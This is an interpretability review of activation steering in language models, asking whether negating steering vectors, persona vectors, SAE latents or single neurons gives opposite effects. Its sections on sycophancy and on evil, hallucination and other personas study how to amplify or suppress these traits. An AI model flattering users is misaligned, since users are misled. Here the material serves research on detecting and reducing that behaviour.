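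On some inputs, steering has the opposite of its usual effect. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, describe a 2024 study in which Tan and colleagues found that such inputs made up between 3 and 50 percent of the total in some combinations of model, dataset and layer. Tan and colleagues attributed these reversals to spurious correlations like the one with option A. Braun and others later found them mainly with vectors that separate the positive and negative examples poorly.

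An average can hide the inputs on which steering has the opposite effect. If steering raises the score by 1 on 70 percent of inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average is +0.4, which looks like a weak but consistent effect. Reversing the vector would only swap which inputs improve and which get worse. Similarly, for the dense latents whose topics change from text to text, a negated direction can have a clear effect in each passage but no constant meaning across passages.

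*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* uses two scores to describe how a latent's effect varies between contexts. The signed score is low if the effect reverses between contexts. The absolute score measures only whether the effects lie along one line, in either direction. A latent that makes certain words more likely in half of its contexts and the same words less likely in the other half would have a low signed score and a high absolute score.

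### Vectors that steer backwards

Torop and colleagues found a more systematic reversal. Some vectors separate texts with a trait from texts without it very well, yet adding them reliably suppresses the trait and subtracting them promotes it. They found these inverted vectors in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, across five concepts. In Olmo, texts that show myopia, a preference for short-term rewards, had higher projections onto one such vector, but adding it steered the model away from myopia.

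The vectors are mean differences in the outputs of single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Torop and colleagues required an inverted vector to distinguish the two kinds of text, have a large effect, and lower the trait score fairly steadily as the coefficient rose. They excluded coefficients that degraded the text, so incoherence can't easily explain the result.

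Their measure of the effect's size compares the highest average score at a negative or zero coefficient with the lowest at a positive or zero coefficient. A vector could therefore qualify even if only subtracting it changed the score. The plots of both signs matter because this single number can't show whether the two halves of the curve mirror each other.

To see how the reversal happens, Torop and colleagues looked at later attention heads that also detect the trait. They measured how much steering an earlier head changes a later head's score $S$ for the trait, in units of that score's usual variation:

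$$\kappa = \frac{\text{average change in } S}{\text{standard deviation of } S}$$

A value of $\kappa = -0.5$ means that adding the vector lowers the later head's score by half a standard deviation, as though the text showed less of the trait. Ordinary steering vectors raised these later scores, while inverted ones lowered them. Torop and colleagues treat this as a sign of the reversal rather than its cause.

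One possible cause is a later component that overcorrects. If a head's signal goes up by 1 and a later component subtracts twice that signal, the net change is −1. The depletion neurons that Gerstner and Schütze found could do this, since they weaken the direction they read. But nobody has traced an inverted vector through a model to such a component.

Computing $\kappa$ doesn't require generating any text, so researchers can use it to choose the sign of each vector before steering. Torop and colleagues tried this with inference-time intervention (ITI), which steers many heads at once, chosen for how well they detect the trait. If seven of ten equally strong heads steer forwards and three backwards, their net effect is that of four heads, and reversing the three would raise it to that of ten. Choosing signs this way improved the results in 27 of 30 cases, by between 0.9 and 138 percent.

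For the inverted vectors, texts with a trait have positive projections and texts without it have negative ones, yet a push in the negative direction strengthens the trait. This weakens the common inference from such projections that a negative push will suppress the trait.

### Two-sided tests with personas

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, using contrasting instructions instead of contrasting answers. According to *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026), the method uses five pairs of system prompts, each with one prompt meant to bring out a trait and one meant to suppress it. The model answers 20 questions under every prompt, giving 200 responses. The vector is the average activation on the responses with the trait minus the average on the neutral ones.

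If a persona vector is made by contrasting responses that show a trait with neutral ones, its negative points towards neutral text, not towards the trait's opposite. Suppose responses with the trait have an average projection of 4 and neutral ones 1. Subtracting 3 from a response with the trait moves it to the neutral average. Subtracting 3 from a neutral response moves it to −2, below both averages, where the activation may be unlike those the model normally produces. The negative of a vector made by contrasting "evil" with "kind" would point towards kind responses, though the vector might still not work equally well in both directions.

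Chen and colleagues mainly used negative coefficients to suppress traits. Izawa and colleagues tested both positive and negative coefficients with six personas in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Three were related to safety (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) and three to personality (humorous, passionate and "loser", a chronically helpless persona). A judge model scored each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and they averaged the results over five runs.

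Strong enough steering damaged the text with either sign, but coherence collapsed at smaller coefficients, and more steeply, when steering amplified the trait than when it suppressed it. This held for all six personas in both models. The proposed explanation is that suppression moves the model towards the neutral text it usually writes, while amplification moves it towards text it rarely writes.

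The explanation fits the geometry above, but the coherence scores could exaggerate the difference. The judge's instructions for scoring coherence cover clarity, confusion and hallucination, so a successful hallucination persona would lose points for hallucinating, and even a coherent loser might seem confused. The humorous and passionate personas are less affected by this problem and show the same pattern. Izawa and colleagues also checked the judge's scores against human ratings.

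Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.5 percent for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths where the text had fallen apart. In Qwen, perplexity didn't show the asymmetry because it worsened by a similar amount with either sign. In Llama, it rose more with positive steering. Researchers who relied on MMLU could therefore report that a negated vector had no side effects when it had ruined the model's prose.

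Some of the damage comes from where researchers add the vector. Izawa and colleagues found that three attention heads in one layer contributed most to the persona vectors, and that steering only these heads amplified the personas with much less loss of coherence. Damage on only one side of a dose-response curve may therefore come from the intervention rather than from what that side represents.

They also found that, in the layers before the one that contains these heads, the persona vectors computed from neighbouring attention and MLP outputs pointed in opposite directions. One component's output moved the residual stream towards the persona, and the next component's output moved it back. Both vectors come from the same contrast, so the opposite directions don't represent opposite traits. This kind of cancellation could also make a vector steer backwards.

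### Subtracting sycophancy or adding criticism

If subtracting sycophancy produced an opposite trait, the model might act like a critic. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares subtracting sycophancy with steering toward a critical role. The experiments steered a Gemma and a Qwen model with a CAA vector for sycophancy, vectors for critical and conformist roles, and ten random vectors, at positive and negative coefficients.

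The CAA vector lowered sycophancy with a negative coefficient, as expected, while the critical roles lowered it with a positive one. In Gemma, the effect of the critical roles stood out from that of the random vectors at a coefficient of 1,000 and was largest at 2,000. Qwen was more sensitive, and the effects of the critical roles and the CAA vector converged at 200 in either direction. By 500, some conditions had degraded.

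These results are compatible with the two vectors pointing in opposite directions, but they don't require it, because subtracting a tendency to agree and adding a tendency to find faults can lower the same score through different mechanisms. A cosine near −1 between the sycophancy vector $s$ and the critical-role vector $r$ would suggest that they lie along one axis. If the cosine were near 0, steering with either vector should leave the projection onto the other largely unchanged, even though the scores are similar.

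The study left conditions with degraded output out of its curves. This is a reasonable way to avoid counting gibberish as an absence of sycophancy, but it means the curves don't show how soon steering with each sign degrades the output.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) separates sycophantic agreement from agreement with facts and measures how much a sycophancy steering direction overlaps with each. The two kinds of agreement occupied distinct locations in activation space, but their main dimensions captured nearly equal shares of the steering direction, with a ratio of 0.94. Subtracting the direction is therefore likely to reduce agreement in general, which would make the model more like the contrarian model in the earlier table than the honest one.

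This prediction comes from geometry, and overlap alone doesn't establish an effect. In the study, more than 88 percent of steered responses were valid for every type of question at coefficients up to 2.0, so output collapse doesn't explain the changes in agreement at those strengths. At 4.0, fewer than 68 percent were valid.

A vector for "agrees with false claims but not with true ones" would be a better candidate for removing sycophancy without making the model contrarian. A researcher could build it by subtracting the average activation on factual agreement from the average on sycophantic agreement. They would still need to test the negated vector, since it would point towards agreement with true claims, which isn't the same as disagreement with false ones.

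### When one direction is easier than the other

Calm and storm are closer to semantic opposites than a persona and its absence. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) used a vector for this contrast to steer continuations of passages from *Typhoon*, Joseph Conrad's story of a steamship in a storm. The researchers used five passages with a wind force of at most 2 on the Beaufort scale and five with at least 10, and steered continuations of each toward calm and toward storm. They generated 4,480 continuations while looking for good settings.

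*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) reports that steering from calm to storm was easy, while steering from storm to calm was harder. The difference could come from the direction or from the passages themselves. The continuation of a storm passage has to account for the waves, damage and frightened sailors already in it, while a calm sea places fewer constraints on what happens next. Steering worked best in the middle layers at fairly high strengths, but coherence suffered at those strengths.

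Izawa and colleagues found that suppression damaged the text less than amplification did, whereas here pushing towards the more dramatic text gave better control. These findings are compatible because a push can easily reach its target and still damage the text.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) steered a model's choices between two tasks and also found that the starting point mattered. With contrastive steering at a coefficient of 0.06, the choice followed the direction of the push almost every time, whatever persona the model had. Results varied when the push applied to only one task and both tasks were harmless. Positive steering then raised the choice probability to at most about 0.5 for the default assistant, but above 0.7 for an evil persona. A weak response to one sign may therefore reflect the model's current persona rather than a missing end of the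 direction. The published curves stop at 0.06 because coherence declines at higher coefficients, to about 90 percent at 0.10.

In a study of mathematical concepts, researchers added and subtracted concept vectors in two reasoning models, R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-32B. They then had the unsteered model read each completion and measured its projection on the same vector. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports that subtracting a vector could raise this projection. Subtraction should have lowered it if the vector simply made the model write about the concept.

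At these steering strengths, the completions the researchers inspected were incoherent, with repeated connectives after addition and stray punctuation after subtraction. At a strength of 1.3, 94 percent of the words were connectives such as "So" and "Therefore". Random directions didn't produce this, so the damage was specific to the vector. Neither stray punctuation nor a string of connectives is the opposite of a mathematical concept. If adding and subtracting a vector break a model in different ways, that is evidence that the two signs have different effects, but not that either effect has a meaning.

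At low strengths, the steered text stayed nearly normal with either sign. The unsteered model's average loss on this text rose by at most 0.07 for the smaller model and 0.04 for the larger one, so tokens became at most about 7 percent less likely on average. Comparing the two signs is more informative at low strengths than at 1.3, although the effects are smaller.

### Negating a latent that is never negative

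In a standard SAE, a latent's activation is zero or positive. During training, the SAE learns to reconstruct activations by adding multiples of the latent's decoder vector $d$, such as $0d$ or $3d$, but it never adds $-3d$. Although $-3d$ is a valid vector in activation space, neither the training loss nor the latent's description gives it a meaning.

A latent that detects Korean text has positive values on Korean texts and is zero on others, such as texts about tax law, chess or HTTP requests. Lowering it from 3 to 0 therefore matches a difference in the data, but setting it to −3 gives it a value that neither group has. The result might be text that avoids Korean, text in a language unlike Korean, or text about an unrelated subject whose features happen to overlap with $-d$. A researcher can't predict which from the label "Korean".

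One exception is when another latent has the decoder vector $-d$, as in the pairs among dense latents. Steering the first latent by −3 is then the same change as steering the second by +3, so the second latent's examples describe what the negative side of the first does. Another exception is a signed SAE such as AbsTopK, which also learns from negative activations, although its steering tests only pushed towards safer responses.

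The residual stream may also have a negative projection on $d$ in ordinary text, even though the latent's activation stays at zero. For example, another latent whose decoder vector has a cosine of −0.5 with $d$ adds −3 to the projection when its activation is 6. The SAE's training doesn't give $-3d$ its own description, but this doesn't show that the model never encounters such values.

To check whether steering produces unusual values, a researcher can measure the projection on a large collection of texts. Suppose it ranges from −1 to 6. Subtracting 5 from a Korean text's projection of 5 gives 0, which is ordinary, but subtracting 5 from an English text's projection of 0 gives −5, which no text in the collection produced. A value within the range can still be unusual in combination with the rest of the stream. The researcher should also compare the steered outputs with those of texts that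 reach the same negative value naturally. If the two sets of outputs have nothing in common, the steering experiment doesn't show what negative values normally do.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers have multiplied features' activations by negative numbers to find out which features matter for a prompt. A post in their online publication, the Transformer Circuits Thread, gives the example "What is the color of a sapphire?" Three features seemed related to blue, judging by the tokens they raised most, but only one had an effect when steered this way. The researchers collected ten such groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked the model Opus 4.7 to use different kinds of information to pick out the effective one in each group.

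Multiplication suits this purpose because it leaves inactive features unchanged. With a multiplier of −2, an activation of 3 becomes −6 and an activation of 0 stays at 0. Multiplying by −2 subtracts $9d$, though, whereas removing the feature subtracts only $3d$. A change in the answer could therefore come from the loss of "blue" or from the additional $-6d$, and distinguishing them would require a separate test with the activation set to zero. The researchers chose groups in which exactly one feature had an effect, so the examples don't show how often this happens. They do show that features with similar descriptions of their positive activations can have different effects when their activations are made negative.

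### Pushing every neuron of Qwen3-8B up and down

The largest two-sided experiment used single neurons. Joshua Fonseca Rivera's *Neuron Persona Library*, from October 2026, pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down before asking the model who it was. With $w$ as the neuron's output vector, the change after layer $L$ was

$$h_L \leftarrow h_L + c\,w, \qquad c = \pm\,\alpha\,\frac{r_L}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

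Here $r_L$ is the median length of the residual stream at that layer over the prompt's tokens, excluding the first token. Dividing by the length of $w$ makes the steering vector equally long for every neuron in a layer at a given $\alpha$. The procedure tried $\alpha = 1.25$, 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5, in that order, until it got a coherent reply, which it kept.

The experiment produced 1,891,603 replies, or about two for each of the 884,736 combinations of neuron and sign. A judge model, Claude Haiku 5.5, sorted the replies into categories. In 34,220 persona replies, equal to 3.9 percent of the number of combinations, the steered model gave an identity other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

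These figures pool the two signs, and the library has no score for whether a neuron's two replies are related, but its data could be used for a first test. If the chance of a persona were 3.9 percent for each sign of every neuron, independently of the other sign, about 660 neurons would give a persona in both directions. A much higher count would mean that a neuron that gives a persona in one direction is more likely to give one in the other. Each layer would have to be tested separately, because a layer where personas are common would raise the overall count even if the two signs were independent. Even then, the two personas needn't be opposites. For example, pushing one neuron up made the model call itself a smallpox virus, which has no obvious opposite.

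The retries complicate such comparisons because the saved replies for a neuron's two signs can come from steering at different strengths. One sign might give a coherent reply at 1.25 and the other only at 0.5. If one sign consistently needed weaker steering, that would suggest the model tolerates that direction less well.

The pushes are also unlike the neuron's normal activity because they bypass its gate and can be much larger. For a stream of length 100 and an output vector of length 0.5, the coefficient at $\alpha = 1.25$ is 250. If the neuron's strongest activation on ordinary text is 10, the push is 25 times as large as its largest contribution there.

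Some neurons rarely push in one of the two steering directions during normal operation. The "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe has strong activations only on the negative side, so it hardly ever adds a positive multiple of $w$. Steering such a neuron upward tests the effect of a direction in activation space rather than something the neuron normally does. Identifying which replies correspond to a direction the neuron actually uses would require combining the library with records of each neuron's activations, such as those in GLUScope.

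The library's documentation lists further limits. The library used a single prompt, and a neuron may have other effects on other prompts. No human checked the judge's labels. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when only the computer's grouping of the requests was different. Clear personas were more stable, and 536 of the 580 rerun in three groupings reappeared.

In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Breen adapted the method to Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. Breen first pushed 400 random neurons, ten from each layer, in both directions, and later added neurons from promising layers. Pushes in both directions produced odd characters, including a water-hen from one upward push and a departed spirit and the "Mayor of Vanity" from two downward pushes.

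Unlike in Qwen, a persona in Talkie's replies isn't evidence that steering had an effect, because Talkie often answers as a historical person without steering. Breen therefore compared steered replies with unsteered ones. Breen also warns that strong steering can push the model's activations outside their natural range, and treats a surprising reply as a lead for further work rather than proof of what a neuron does.

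### Choosing neurons, and their sign, by what they do

The library pushed every neuron, regardless of its function. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap first chose neurons that seemed relevant to a behaviour, then steered with those neurons' output vectors. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search found the neurons using the passages that activate each one most, automated descriptions, and estimates of what its output vector contributes. The vectors steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did, without labelled examples or any training of their own.

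The result supports the view that an output vector can have a usable meaning outside the contexts in which its neuron is normally active, but it doesn't show that the vector's negative has one too. For example, if $w$ is the output vector of the "John" neuron, a researcher has to add $-w$ to make "John" more likely. The fact that this works is little evidence of what adding a large positive multiple of $w$ would do.

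Output vectors have one advantage over vectors built from average activations, which is that the neuron's own activity gives a more direct clue about which sign to use. A mean difference gives the direction the stream moves when a trait is present, but pushing in that direction can have the opposite effect, as it did with the inverted vectors. For a neuron, $a\,w$ is exactly what it adds to the stream, so if its activation is strongly negative on the relevant texts, the negative sign is the one to try first. Later layers can still respond in unexpected ways, particularly when the push is much larger than the neuron's usual contribution or applies to tokens on which the gate would have been closed.
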